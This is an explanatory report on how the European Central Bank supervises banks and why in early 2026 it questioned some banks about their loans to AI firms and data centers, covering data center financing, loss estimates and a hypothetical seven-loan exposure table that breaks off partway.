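# The European Central Bank's scrutiny of bank lending to AI firms and data centers

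## How the ECB supervises banks and how data centers are financed

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area and has supervised the area's largest banks since November 2014. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the ECB was asking a small number of these banks for details of their lending to artificial intelligence (AI) firms and to data centers, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that run AI. Companies are borrowing very large sums to build data centers, some of it from European banks, either directly or through investment funds that borrow from banks. If demand for AI computing falls short of the builders' expectations, borrowers may fail to repay part of that debt, and the ECB has to judge how much of the loss would reach the banks.

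### Who supervises whom

The EU's governments created the present system in October 2013 with Council Regulation 1024/2013. The ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks. National supervisors, such as BaFin in Germany, supervise the rest, but the ECB oversees their work and can take over the supervision of a bank from them. A bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they exceed a fifth of its home country's economic output and are at least €5 billion. The ECB also directly supervises the three most significant banks in each country, which include some fairly small banks in small countries. In total, it directly supervises a little over a hundred banks.

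Each significant bank has its own joint supervisory team, with staff from the ECB and the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates. According to the ECB's *Supervisory Manual* (2024), a coordinator at the ECB leads the team for three to five years. The team plans the year's work, talks to the bank's managers and calls on specialists elsewhere in the ECB who study one risk, such as credit, across all banks.

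Formal decisions involve more steps. The Supervisory Board, which includes the ECB and the national supervisors, prepares a draft, and the bank may comment. The Governing Council, the ECB's highest body, then has up to ten working days to object. If it doesn't, the decision stands. The ECB has shortened this process for simpler matters, and senior managers now take more than half of all supervisory decisions, according to its *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025).

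ECB Banking Supervision is the ECB's supervisory arm, and it works with national supervisors in a system called the Single Supervisory Mechanism. It is separate from the side of the ECB that sets interest rates. The Governing Council discusses the two sides' work in separate meetings, and staff may share confidential information between them only under strict conditions. The ECB's twice-yearly *Financial Stability Review* comes from the central-banking side, so a warning there about AI debt is a view of the financial system as a whole, not a supervisor's finding about any bank.

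The joint supervisory team combines its work once a year in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), in which it scores the bank's business model, governance, capital and main risks. Since 2023, teams have done a core assessment every year and examined selected risks in depth over several years, instead of covering everything each time. They discuss draft results with the bank between mid-June and mid-July and send the final outcome by the end of October.

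That outcome includes a capital requirement specific to the bank, on top of the legal minimum for all banks. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses. In the 2025 SREP, the median extra requirement was 2.3% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. For the 2026 round, the ECB changed its method so that its teams set the extra requirement risk by risk and can account for a risk that an average score would hide. A bank with an unusual concentration of loans to one industry could, in principle, have to hold more capital because of it.

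### How supervisors ask questions

Most contact is informal. A member of the joint supervisory team calls or writes, and the bank answers. Staff ask these questions without an ECB decision, and the ECB has stressed that staff communications carry little legal weight. According to PwC Legal, the ECB argued in a dispute with the Spanish bank Santander that a staff opinion about capital rules set no deadline and left the bank free to follow its own reading. The ECB had a reason to argue this, since a bank cannot ask the EU's courts to annul an act that has no legal effect. The ECB (2026) has also reclassified its published guides to emphasize that they do not bind banks. A bank still has good reason to answer staff questions, because the people asking also prepare its yearly scores.

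The ECB has a stronger legal basis in Article 10 of the regulation, which lets it require a bank to provide all the information needed for supervision, including at regular intervals and in a set format. The same duty applies to the bank's holding companies and staff, and to outside firms that perform tasks for the bank. None of them may refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. The ECB could clearly use this power to demand a list of every loan to a data center, with the borrower, the tenant and the repayment date.

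However, Article 10's list does not include borrowers or investment funds that lend in place of banks, unless they do outsourced work for a bank. The ECB therefore has no general power under this article to make a data center developer or a fund open its books. It sees them through the bank's files, which won't identify a fund's own borrowers if the bank never asked who they were.

In a horizontal or thematic review, supervisors put the same questions to a sample of banks and compare the answers. The regulation has no separate article for these reviews. Supervisors may run one through workshops and voluntary answers, or may use Article 10 to compel replies. The comparison can help them spot questionable assumptions that would look reasonable in isolation, such as one bank assuming that a data center will keep its value for twenty years when four others assume ten. The results feed into each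 bank's SREP.

On-site inspection is the ECB's most thorough tool. Article 11 lets the ECB investigate a bank by examining and copying its records and obtaining explanations from its employees. Article 12 adds the right to enter the bank's premises, without warning if the inspection requires it. Investigations and inspections both need an ECB decision, a requirement that Article 10 does not mention. If national law also requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the ECB's decision is genuine and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

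Supervisors usually plan inspections together with their other work and send each bank an outline of the coming year's program before the year begins. In 2025 they launched 163 on-site inspections at significant banks and 77 investigations of the internal models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, according to the ECB's annual report on supervision. Forty of the inspections concerned credit risk, at 35 different banks, or about a third of all significant banks. An inspection often covers only part of a bank's lending, so supervisors who choose to examine data center loans have to leave out something else.

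### When a bank does not fix a problem

When supervisors identify a weakness at a bank, they call it a "finding", and they call the remedy they ask for a "measure". They grade findings by severity from F1, the mildest, to F4. Since July 2025, a bank has been able to certify for itself that it has dealt with an F1 or F2 finding, keeping the evidence for five years in case supervisors want to check it. For F3 and F4 findings, the joint supervisory team reviews the bank's plan and tests the evidence before closing the finding.

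If the bank does too little, the ECB can increase the pressure in steps:

1. The team makes a recommendation or writes to the bank outside the formal decision procedure, and raises the matter with its managers more often.
2. The ECB adopts a binding decision with a deadline. Article 16 of the regulation allows it to demand more capital, more frequent reports or better risk controls. It may also dictate how the bank sets money aside for loan losses, restrict a line of business or order the bank to sell it.
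3. If the bank breaches the decision, the ECB can charge a periodic penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover, for at most six months.
4. The ECB can fine the bank for the breach, by up to twice the profit it gained or the loss it avoided, where anyone can work that out, or up to 10% of annual turnover.

The ECB can combine these steps and need not take them in order. A periodic penalty is meant to make a bank comply, while a fine punishes the bank and may follow even after the breach has ended. Article 16 lets the ECB act if a bank breaches the rules, or if the ECB determines in its supervisory review that the bank's controls and capital do not ensure sound management and coverage of its risks. The second ground is probably the most useful part of the article for new kinds of loans, because it does not require a breach.

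Climate risk offers the clearest recent record of how often the ECB penalizes banks that don't comply with its decisions. In 2023 and 2024 the ECB issued 37 binding decisions on how banks manage climate and environmental risks, and 31 of them threatened daily penalties. The great majority of the banks complied before their deadlines, so the threat usually seems to be enough. In November 2025 the ECB imposed a periodic penalty on a bank that had not completed a climate risk assessment in time; Mondaq's *ECB climate related enforcement* describes it as the first climate-related penalty that the ECB disclosed.

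Fines are more common across the whole system, but modest. They totaled €27.9 million in 2024, including a single ECB penalty of €10.4 million (Machado, 2025, *Sanctions*). Machado, who sits on the Supervisory Board, acknowledged that supervisors had used fines cautiously since the system began. The ECB and national supervisors conducted 370 sanctioning proceedings in 2025, by the ECB's count, which excludes periodic penalties. For a bank with hundreds of billions of euros in assets, an order to hold more capital is likely to cost far more than any of these fines.

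Supervisors also had a backlog of about 12,000 unfinished measures at the end of 2025, or roughly 100 for each significant bank, according to *Timely remediation for more resilient banks* (Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues, 2026). The paper announced a review from October 2026 in which supervisors would drop or simplify follow-up on the least important measures. A new finding about data center loans would add to this backlog, and how closely supervisors followed it up would depend largely on its severity grade.

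### How a data center is paid for

A data center project starts when a sponsor, usually a property developer, an infrastructure fund or a technology company, secures land and a supply of electricity. The sponsor sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the project and borrow against it. Lenders to this company have a claim on the site and its rent, but normally not on the sponsor's other business. The structure can also keep the debt off the sponsor's balance sheet, depending on who controls the company under accounting rules.

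The sponsor contributes its own money as equity, which takes the first losses. Lenders provide the rest, often well over half of the cost. They usually want a signed lease before they commit. The most attractive tenant is a hyperscaler, one of the few technology companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet, that run very large cloud computing networks. It may sign a lease of ten or fifteen years before the building exists.

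Banks typically come in at the next stage, with a construction loan that they pay out in steps as the work progresses. No rent is coming in yet, so interest is either added to the debt or paid from a reserve that the lenders have financed in advance. The loan may last two to four years. To repay it, the special purpose vehicle must take out a long-term loan or sell a bond once the tenant has moved in. If investors are no longer willing to lend by then, the banks are left with a loan that they had meant to hold only briefly.

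The long-term debt suits insurers and pension funds because they have payments to make decades ahead. Slok (2026), in *AI and Financial Stability*, sees this as a reason for calm. Companies financed the technology boom of the late 1990s largely with shares and short-term bank credit, whereas much more of the money for AI comes from long-term investors. A pension fund cannot suffer a run the way a bank can, so Slok expects any correction to be slower and more orderly.

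Slok works for Apollo, an investment firm that arranges and sells this kind of lending, and the argument covers only part of the risk. Funding from long-term investors protects against lenders all demanding repayment at once, but not against a tenant that stops paying rent. The argument also leaves out the construction stage, when banks hold the loan and rely on those investors to replace them.

Data centers also borrow through private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make instead of banks and that do not trade on public markets. Funds may lend to the special purpose vehicle sooner than a bank would, or agree to be repaid after other lenders, in return for more interest. Many funds also borrow from banks so they can lend more. A bank's exposure, the amount it could lose if a borrower or someone the borrower depends on fails, can therefore be direct, through a loan to the data center,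 or indirect, through a loan to a fund that lends to the data center. Indirect exposure is harder to spot. Banks can shed some of the risk, for instance by paying an investor to bear part of the losses in a synthetic risk transfer.

Besides renting data centers, hyperscalers build their own and finance them by selling bonds, often without a special purpose vehicle. By Slok's figures, AI-linked companies accounted for $140 billion of net new investment-grade bonds (those with safer credit ratings) in the first part of 2026, compared with $146 billion for all other issuers. For riskier, high-yield bonds, the figures were $21 billion and $34 billion. Hyperscalers and chip makers also guarantee many private data center loans. Slok reasons that such a loan carries the same risk as the guarantor's own bonds, with land and chips as extra protection. That holds if the guarantee covers the whole debt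 for its full term, but many separate loans would still depend on the same few companies.

### What lenders look at

Lenders look first at the tenant's credit, because the special purpose vehicle can usually repay only from rent. A young AI firm may promise a higher rent than Microsoft, one of the world's most profitable companies, but its ability to pay depends on whether it can keep raising money. Lenders also check the lease for clauses that let the tenant leave early or refuse a building that is delivered late.

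Lenders compare the length of the lease with the life of the loan. If a ten-year lease ends with 40% of the debt still owed, repaying the rest depends on the tenant renewing or on another tenant wanting a building designed for the computers of a decade earlier. A loan that the rent fully repays during the lease avoids this problem but requires larger annual payments.

A finished data center earns nothing until it is connected to the grid, which can take years in crowded regions. A late connection delays the first rent payment while interest accrues on the construction loan, and it may allow the tenant to leave the lease. A site with plenty of power in the right place keeps much of its value even if the tenant leaves, because other companies will want the connection.

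Chips lose their value sooner than buildings. Slok gives a data center a useful life of 20 years, which is plausible for the building, but also counts chips among the long-lived collateral. Collateral is property that a lender may take and sell if the borrower does not pay. Large technology companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, and each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity, which lowers what anyone will pay to use the old ones. The risk to a bank depends on who owns the chips. A hyperscaler often rents the building and brings its own machines, so the bank has lent against the land, building and power supply. If the borrower bought the chips with the loan, it has to repay the loan faster than the chips lose value.

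### From risk to expected loss

Banks turn these judgments into numbers. The probability of default (PD) is a bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a stated period, usually a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if that happened, after selling the collateral. Together they give:

expected loss = PD × LGD × exposure

A €200 million loan with a probability of default (PD) of 1% and a loss given default (LGD) of 30% has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.30 × €200 million, or €0.6 million. If the tenant's finances weaken, the PD might rise to 3%. If the value of the site and chips also falls, the LGD might rise to 50%. The expected loss would then be €3 million, five times as much, even if the borrower had not missed a payment.

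The probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) are likely to move together. A slump in demand for AI computing would weaken the tenant's finances and lower the price that the building and its chips would fetch. A bank that estimates PD and LGD separately, each from calmer years, will tend to underestimate the expected loss.

The bank records expected losses as a provision, setting aside money and reducing its profit. For a healthy loan, the provision covers losses from defaults possible within the next twelve months. If the risk of default rises significantly after the bank makes the loan, accounting rules require the provision to cover possible defaults over the loan's whole remaining life, which can make it several times larger. Losses beyond the provisions reduce the bank's capital.

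In 2025, inspectors found weaknesses in how banks estimated the probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) on ordinary loans, and in how they recognized that a loan had become riskier. As a result, some provisions may have been too small. Estimating losses is harder for data centers built for AI. Few of them have been through a downturn, so banks have little evidence of how often such borrowers default or what their buildings sell for afterwards.

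Circular financing, in which AI firms own stakes in, lend to and buy from one another, makes even the tenant's income hard to assess. A chip maker might invest in an AI developer, which uses the money to rent computing power from a cloud company, which borrows to buy chips from the same chip maker. The contracts are real, and suppliers in many industries help finance their customers' purchases. If the developer finds enough paying users, their payments cover the spending of all three companies. If it does not, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment, and the cloud company is left with debts and idle machines. A bank that had lent to all three would in effect be exposed to a single risk. To detect this, a supervisor would have to check where each borrower's customers get their money, as well as how much the bank has lent to each borrower.

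## November 2024 to January 2026: warnings about share prices widen to debt

In November 2024 the ECB's main financial worry about AI was the price of technology shares. A year later it was also watching the debt financing AI construction, and in January 2026 three economists at the Bank for International Settlements explained why that debt was likely to grow. The ECB's supervisors published their plan for 2026–28 during the same period. The interpretation of the events of February 2026 depends partly on whether that plan already included questions about lending to AI firms.

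### A possible bubble in shares

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2024) came out on 20 November 2024, after US share indices had reached record highs. A handful of American companies accounted for a growing part of the market's value and profits, and the ECB wrote that this concentration "raises concerns over the possibility of an AI-related asset price bubble". News outlets used the word "bubble" in headlines such as The Star's *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024), but the ECB had only said that one was possible.

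It was mainly concerned about the euro area's non-bank financial firms, such as investment funds, insurers and pension funds. By mid-2024, US securities made up almost 15% of their assets. Investment funds held twice as much in American shares as in euro area shares, and about 28% of their holdings in non-financial companies was in 25 companies. Most of the increase in concentration came from rising prices rather than new purchases, so a fund could become heavily dependent on a few technology companies without deciding to.

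The ECB described how losses could spread from there. If a large technology company's profits disappoint, its shares fall and the funds that own them lose value. Some investors then withdraw their money. Many funds keep little cash, so they have to sell other assets, including corporate bonds. Those sales lower the assets' prices and may prompt more withdrawals. In a simulation for the Review, the ECB's Andrzej Sowiński assumed that funds had one day to sell. Large withdrawals moved the prices of hard-to-sell corporate bonds substantially compared with their normal swings, but had a relatively small effect on government bonds. Allowing even a little more time reduced these effects.

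In a milder shock in early August 2024, share prices fell sharply, but investors withdrew little from the riskier funds and soon put more money in. This did not reassure the ECB much, because good US economic data and plentiful cash in the financial system had helped prices recover, and both might be missing next time.

Banks played a small part in this account. When the ECB discussed bad loans in 2024, it focused on commercial property companies, small businesses and poorer households. The large technology companies still paid for most of their investment out of profits, so a fall in their share prices would have hurt shareholders far more than lenders.

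### Debt joins the list of concerns

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2025* (2025) reported still higher prices and concentration. The "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) had gained 58% since 8 April 2025, while the other companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had gained 24%. Both figures are large partly because the ECB measured them from the low that followed new US tariffs. The five most valuable companies, about 1% of those in the S&P 500, made up around 30% of the index's value. In the euro area's main index, the top three, also about 1% of the companies, made up around 10%.

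Even so, the ECB did not conclude that there was a bubble. It noted that many internet companies had made no profit in 2000, whereas the hyperscalers had high margins, varied businesses and little debt. Heavy bond sales in early 2026 soon made the point about debt out of date. Investors in a survey the ECB cited were split on whether AI shares were in a bubble. Its main reservation was that circular business among AI firms may have supported some of their earnings growth.

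The ECB also examined how companies were paying for AI. Profits still covered a large part of the spending, but bond investors and private markets, including private credit, had begun to provide more of it. American AI companies had sharply increased their bond sales. Technology companies also made up a much larger share of private lending deals than of the public bond market. These figures cover the whole technology sector, however, and do not show how much of the money went to AI.

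If AI disappoints, shareholders bear the loss at a company without debt, but a company that has borrowed heavily may default and pass part of the loss to its lenders. In private markets, outsiders may not know who those lenders are. The ECB gave the example of First Brands, an American car-parts maker that had borrowed through private credit. Its default in September 2025 caused significant losses at several financial firms in the United States and Switzerland. The ECB said it was difficult to assess the chance of such losses spreading further.

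The 2025 Review also explained more fully how trouble among non-banks could reach banks. Euro area non-banks lend more to banks than they borrow from them, providing funding equal to 17% of banks' liabilities and borrowing the equivalent of 10% of banks' assets. Much of the funding is short-term, and a few large banks receive most of it. A fund that had lost money on AI shares might withdraw its deposits from a bank. If the bank then lent less to other funds, they might have to sell assets as well. Banks could also lose money directly on loans to private credit funds and to the companies those funds finance, a link the ECB examined further in its May 2026 Review.

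On this view, a bank could suffer from an AI slump without having lent to any data centers. The ECB thought in November 2025 that banks could withstand considerable strain, since their return on equity was almost 10% and they had passed that year's stress test. However, its section on AI did not estimate how much banks had lent to AI firms or data centers, so readers could not tell how large a risk direct lending posed.

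### Why cash flow was no longer enough

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is an institution in Basel that central banks own and use for research and cooperation. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS bulletin of 7 January 2026, measured AI investment and examined how companies would pay for it. It used US figures because few other countries record AI investment in enough detail. The views in the bulletin are not necessarily those of the BIS.

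By mid-2025, the United States was spending about 1% of its economic output on data centers, their equipment, and factories for chips and other hardware. With all other computer equipment and software, the total came to 5%, more than at the height of the internet boom in 2000. Data centers alone accounted for 0.5% of output, and forecasts suggested a rise to between 0.8% and 1.3% within five years. The data center figures are approximate because the economists took construction spending from official statistics and assumed that the equipment cost three times as much, a rule of thumb from the consulting firm McKinsey.

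They then looked at the finances of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and found that free cash flow had recently fallen below capital spending. They defined it as:

free cash flow = cash from operations − capital spending

The finding means only that the companies were investing more than half of the cash their operations produced. A company that generates $100 billion from operations and invests $60 billion has a free cash flow of $40 billion and need not borrow. But if its investment doubles to $120 billion while its cash from operations grows by a tenth, to $110 billion, it is $10 billion short. The bulletin's argument for expecting more borrowing therefore depends largely on the forecast that investment will keep growing fast.

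Companies could instead sell new shares, but Aldasoro and colleagues thought this unattractive because AI share prices are volatile and new shares reduce existing owners' stakes. Debt lets a company spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use. Private credit funds can tailor terms to projects whose construction and tenant risks are too great for ordinary bank loans or bonds, so the economists expected these funds to provide a growing part of the money.

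The funds already had over $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI companies, or almost 8% of all their lending, up from less than 1%. The economists expected this to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. They extrapolated from forecasts that AI investment would grow by 50–300%, although growth of 300% would take the total to about $800 billion. They also counted every borrower that a commercial database listed under AI, "big data" or cloud technology, so the $200 billion includes many software companies and does not measure lending to data centers.

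AI companies paid an average interest rate 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark on these loans, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers on loans of similar length. The economists thought this contradicted the companies' share prices, which implied exceptional future profits, because lenders seemed to regard AI companies as ordinary risks. They inferred that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much.

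A less worrying explanation is that lenders get the same interest however well a company does, so they have no reason to charge less because it might become hugely profitable. The comparison also mixes different companies, because private credit funds lend mostly to small and medium-sized firms, whereas the high share prices belong largely to very large ones. Still, lenders charged no clear premium for financing a new industry whose profits were so uncertain.

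### Why the economists still called the risks moderate

Aldasoro and colleagues based their verdict mainly on the size of the boom. At about 1% of economic output, it was similar to the American shale oil and gas boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to the economy. Private credit funds also seemed well diversified. Only about a fifth lent to AI companies, and those loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending.

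The bulletin itself contains evidence that a boom's size is a poor guide to the damage that follows. When earlier booms ended, annual growth fell by more than one percentage point on average, and it fell most after the internet boom, which was comparatively small. The economists added that a stock market crash or debt kept off companies' balance sheets could make the damage worse than past booms suggest. The 5% average is also of little use for judging funds that specialize in AI.

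Central Banking's *Private credit to play bigger role in AI boom* emphasized these reservations and reported that hidden debt might undermine the view that the risks were only moderate. In March 2026 the BIS published a follow-up, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, which called the off-balance-sheet arrangements "shadow borrowing" and noted that banks provided funding lines to the companies involved. The January 2026 assessment of "moderate" risk covered the American economy and the financial system as a whole, so a European supervisor could not tell from it whether any particular bank had lent too much.

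### What the supervisors planned

ECB Banking Supervision presented its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* on 18 November 2025. The two main aims were to help banks withstand geopolitical and economic shocks and to make their computer systems and daily operations more reliable. Lending came under the first aim and AI under the second.

To prevent a new wave of bad loans, the ECB planned a thematic review of underwriting standards, the rules by which a bank decides whom to lend to and on what terms. The review would cover new loans and build on a similar exercise from 2019. If supervisors found problems with the interest rates a bank charged, they would examine its loan pricing more closely. They also planned on-site inspections of how banks approve loans.

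The ECB said it was worried about exporters threatened by tariffs, such as makers of cars, chemicals and medicines. It was also worried about small businesses and commercial property companies, because inspectors had found weaknesses in how banks managed loans to them. Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, told the press that borrowers had defaulted on, or looked unlikely to repay, 4.9% of loans to small and medium-sized businesses and 4.6% of commercial property loans, compared with 1.9% of loans overall (*Introductory statement*, 2025). In the statement, Buch mentioned AI only as a technology that banks were adopting.

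The plan treats AI in the same way. Banks were increasingly using AI to assess borrowers and detect fraud, and the ECB had collected data on this during 2025. It now wanted to concentrate on generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, because it was still new to banking but could change the industry greatly. Supervisors would hold workshops with selected banks to learn how they used it, and work with the European Banking Authority and the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act. They would then decide which uses could affect a bank's soundness and might need a fuller review.

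### Did the plan announce questions about AI lending?

The plan announced work on credit standards in general and on banks' own use of AI, but did not name AI firms or data centers as borrowers. It listed high share prices and the growing links between banks and non-banks as risks, but added no work on AI debt. Reuters's account of the plan, in Insurance Journal's *Europe’s Banks Face ‘Unprecedentedly High’ Risk of Shocks, ECB Warns* (2025), likewise mentioned closer scrutiny of credit standards but not AI lending. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported the ECB's questions about data center loans but linked only the generative AI workshops to the published priorities (carried by Insurance Journal, 2026).

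A review of new lending could include data center loans, since many are new, but the same is true of loans to any growing industry. Banks might also classify some data center loans as commercial property loans, which the plan does discuss. By the ECB's definition, a thematic review covers most of the banks it supervises, whereas Bloomberg described requests to a small number of them. The requests look more like a targeted review, which covers fewer banks and narrower questions, or a "deep dive", in which a joint supervisory team pursues a specific concern at the bank it supervises. The plan listed neither for AI lending.

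The ECB did not have to announce the questions in advance. The plan says that supervisors continue their regular work on other risks alongside the priorities, and a joint supervisory team can ask its bank about any loan. The omission therefore does not show whether supervisors had overlooked AI lending or had already decided to examine it.

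## February 2026: the ECB asks banks about loans to AI firms and data centers

On 23 February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the ECB had asked a small number of banks for more details of their lending to areas including data centers. The story, which Insurance Journal carried, relied entirely on people who knew about the work and asked not to be named because the matter was not public. An ECB spokesperson declined to comment. The ECB also declined to comment for a follow-up by the trade publication PYMNTS, *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI*.

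Bloomberg did not name the banks or say how many there were. It also did not report what figures the ECB wanted, when they were due, or whether the banks were legally required to provide them. The phrase "areas including data centers" could cover chip makers and power companies, or little beyond data centers. It is also unclear whether the ECB asked about loans to investment funds that lend to data centers. If it asked only about direct loans, even complete answers would leave out much of what a bank could lose.

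Bloomberg also did not report exactly when the work began, only that it started before the previous week's fall in the shares of private credit managers. Those shares had already fallen once that month, along with shares in several other industries.

### Why share prices were falling

Shares in software companies fell first, because investors feared that AI would do the work customers paid those companies for. The heaviest selling followed the release of a plug-in that let Anthropic's AI model Claude handle legal, sales and marketing tasks. An index of large American software and services companies lost nearly 13%, or about $830 billion, in six trading days, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). The next day, 5 February, it fell another 4.6%, bringing the loss since 28 January to about $1 trillion, Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters.

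The fear soon spread to the software companies' lenders. On 3 February, shares in six large managers of private credit and other private investments, including Apollo, Blackstone and Blue Owl, fell by between 3% and 11%, though they recovered some of the loss the next day. Over four weeks, more than $17.7 billion of loans to American technology companies fell to prices that traders consider distressed, according to Fortune's *Trillion Dollar Tech Wipeout Ensnares All Stocks in AI's Path* (2026). Wealth managers' shares fell on 10 February, after a firm called Altruist launched an AI tool for tax planning. Raymond James lost 8.8%, LPL 8.3% and Charles Schwab 7.4%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026).

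The fall that Bloomberg mentioned came on 19 February, after Blue Owl ended quarterly withdrawals from a private credit fund for individual investors, reversing a plan to resume them. It would instead pay investors back gradually, as borrowers repaid or as the fund sold assets. It had also sold about $1.4 billion of loans from three funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl Halts Redemptions on Private Credit Retail Fund* (2026). Blue Owl's shares closed 5.9% lower and its competitors' shares also fell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Asset Manager Shares Sink as Blue Owl Curbs Fund Redemptions* (2026).

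Blue Owl's decision therefore cannot have prompted the ECB's questions. The software selloff had begun three weeks earlier, and Bloomberg's wording does not rule it out as a cause.

The selloff is weak evidence about the safety of data center loans. Investors sold software and wealth management shares because they thought AI might work well enough to put those companies out of business. A bank that has lent to a data center has the opposite worry, that AI will bring in too little revenue for the tenants to pay their rent. A private credit fund that lends to both software companies and data centers could lose money either way, and so could a bank that lends to the fund.

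### Fact-finding or a call for caution

One of Bloomberg's sources said that at least one bank had taken the ECB's attention as a sign to be careful about lending to sectors including data centers. This account does not establish what the ECB intended. PYMNTS, summarizing the story, wrote that the bank had understood the ECB's "wish to signal" caution, but Bloomberg had not reported any such wish.

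The simpler explanation is that the ECB lacked information. If it had wanted banks in general to lend less to data centers, it would have had little reason to approach only a few in private. It could have published a warning or written to every bank active in the market. It could also have set a higher capital requirement for a bank that had already lent too much. Bloomberg reported none of these steps.

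The ECB's public comments from the same weeks fit this explanation, although they concerned lending in general. In Buch's *Interview with Milano Finanza* (2026), published on 28 January, the interviewer suggested that the ECB's coming review of lending standards might lead banks to lend less. Buch replied that the review was "not really about the lending volumes". Supervisors wanted to know whether standards were slipping, and Buch said they did not have very good information about standards for loans to companies.

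A request for information can still make a bank more cautious. A manager who expects to explain each data center loan to the supervisors who score the bank has a reason to insist on a stronger tenant or a larger contribution from the sponsor. The bank in Bloomberg's story may have reacted this way even if the ECB wanted only figures.

If many banks became more cautious, some of the lending would probably move to other lenders. According to *Data Centre Financing* (2026) by the Loan Market Association, a trade body for the loan industry, private credit funds are already willing to finance riskier sites, such as AI data centers whose customers have signed only short contracts. Because banks lend to these funds, they would still bear part of the risk.

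### The review of lending standards

The day after Bloomberg's story, the ECB published *Sound credit, sustainable growth*, a blog post about lending standards by Sharon Donnery, a member of its Supervisory Board. Donnery (2026) warned that banks often make bad loans in good times and may relax their standards to keep up with competitors. The review she described had been planned before the story. It was in the supervisors' November 2025 plan, and an ECB blog post of 22 January had mentioned it.

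Donnery said that in March 2026 the ECB would send a data request to most of the banks it directly supervises, covering new loans of every major type. It would collect a third fewer data points than in the 2019 exercise. Each bank would receive anonymous results to compare with its own. If a bank stood out, supervisors would look for the cause and might send inspectors. Lending had been recovering since the ECB began cutting interest rates in June 2024, and Donnery saw no clear signs that standards had worsened. But Donnery, like Buch, noted that the ECB did not have detailed enough information on loans to companies.

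Donnery's post did not mention AI or data centers, and in the January interview Buch had discussed AI only as a tool that banks use. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, the ECB warned that the growing debts of AI firms could eventually affect banks. It then described how it was monitoring credit quality, lending standards and links to private credit, and cited Donnery's post. By then, at least, it seems to have regarded the review as relevant to lending to AI firms.

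However, the review would probably reveal little about what makes a data center loan risky. One of the indicators Donnery named is the debt service-to-income ratio, which divides a borrower's yearly interest and repayments by its income. If a data center receives €60 million a year in rent and owes its lenders €45 million a year, the ratio is 75% whether the tenant is Microsoft or a young AI firm. A supervisor has to ask about the tenant to tell these loans apart, which is easier in a request to a few banks than in a standard form for most of them.

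### Why banks struggle to find their own exposures

Another banker told Bloomberg that their bank was mapping its exposures to AI firms and found the work complex. It had to consider loans to AI firms and data centers as well as other links, such as loans to their electricity suppliers.

Even a direct loan can be hard to classify. According to the LMA, lenders sometimes treat a loan for a new data center as a property loan, then switch to infrastructure loan terms once a suitable customer has signed a contract. Two parts of the same bank may therefore classify similar loans differently.

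Banks' internal reports are often too general to be useful. Supervisors looked at the information that 22 banks gave their own managers about new loans. Many reported little more than the amount lent, the length of the loans, how borrowers would repay and the type of interest rate. Donnery found little in the reports about the quality of the loans. Buch said that some banks still struggled to combine their risk data so that managers and boards could make informed decisions. Authorities also lack some data. The ECB (2026) and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, said on 12 February that missing data limited their analysis of the links between banks and non-banks, such as investment funds.

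### One data center, seven loans

In a hypothetical example, a developer is building an AI data center in two halves. The first is running, and the second is still under construction. One bank has lent to seven businesses connected with the site.

The developer owns several data centers and has a general credit line of €40 million. For this site it created a special purpose vehicle, which borrowed €150 million from the bank for construction. The developer also promised to cover any shortfall until the second half is complete, a common arrangement, according to the LMA. Serious delays could therefore weaken both borrowers.

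The builder has agreed to a fixed price and a completion date. If costs rise, the builder, which owes the bank €30 million, pays the extra instead of the special purpose vehicle. A local electricity supplier has borrowed €60 million to expand and gets half of its income from the site.

The tenant is a young cloud company that sells computing power to AI developers. It has a €25 million credit line. It rents its chips from a leasing company, which bought them with an €80 million loan from the bank. The LMA reports that lenders often finance chips separately from buildings and commonly want their money back within five years.

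The bank's last link is through a private credit fund, to which it has lent €50 million. The fund has lent to a holding company that owns the special purpose vehicle. The bank has never dealt with the holding company, which can repay the fund only from what remains after the vehicle has paid its own lenders.

A bank can look for its AI lending by industry code, the label that official statistics use to classify each company. The ECB used this method in November 2026 to estimate that banks had committed about €62 billion to AI-related companies. It counted companies with codes for data centers, chips and software in AnaCredit, the euro area central banks' loan-by-loan register of credit to companies. The ECB acknowledged that this missed data centers classified as property rental. The estimate also left out indirect lending, including loans through special purpose vehicles.

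The table applies the same method to the imaginary bank. The fifth column gives the share of each borrower's income that would stop if the tenant failed, and the last column gives the loan multiplied by that share.

| Borrower | Loan (€ million) | Likely industry code | Found? | Share dependent on tenant | Loan × share (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40 | Data centers | Yes | 25% | 10 |
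| Special purpose vehicle | 150 | Property rental | No | 100% | 150 |
| Builder | 30 | Construction | No | 20% | 6 |
| Electricity supplier | 60 | Electricity | No | 50% | 30 |
| Tenant | 25 | Data centers | Yes | 100% | 25 |
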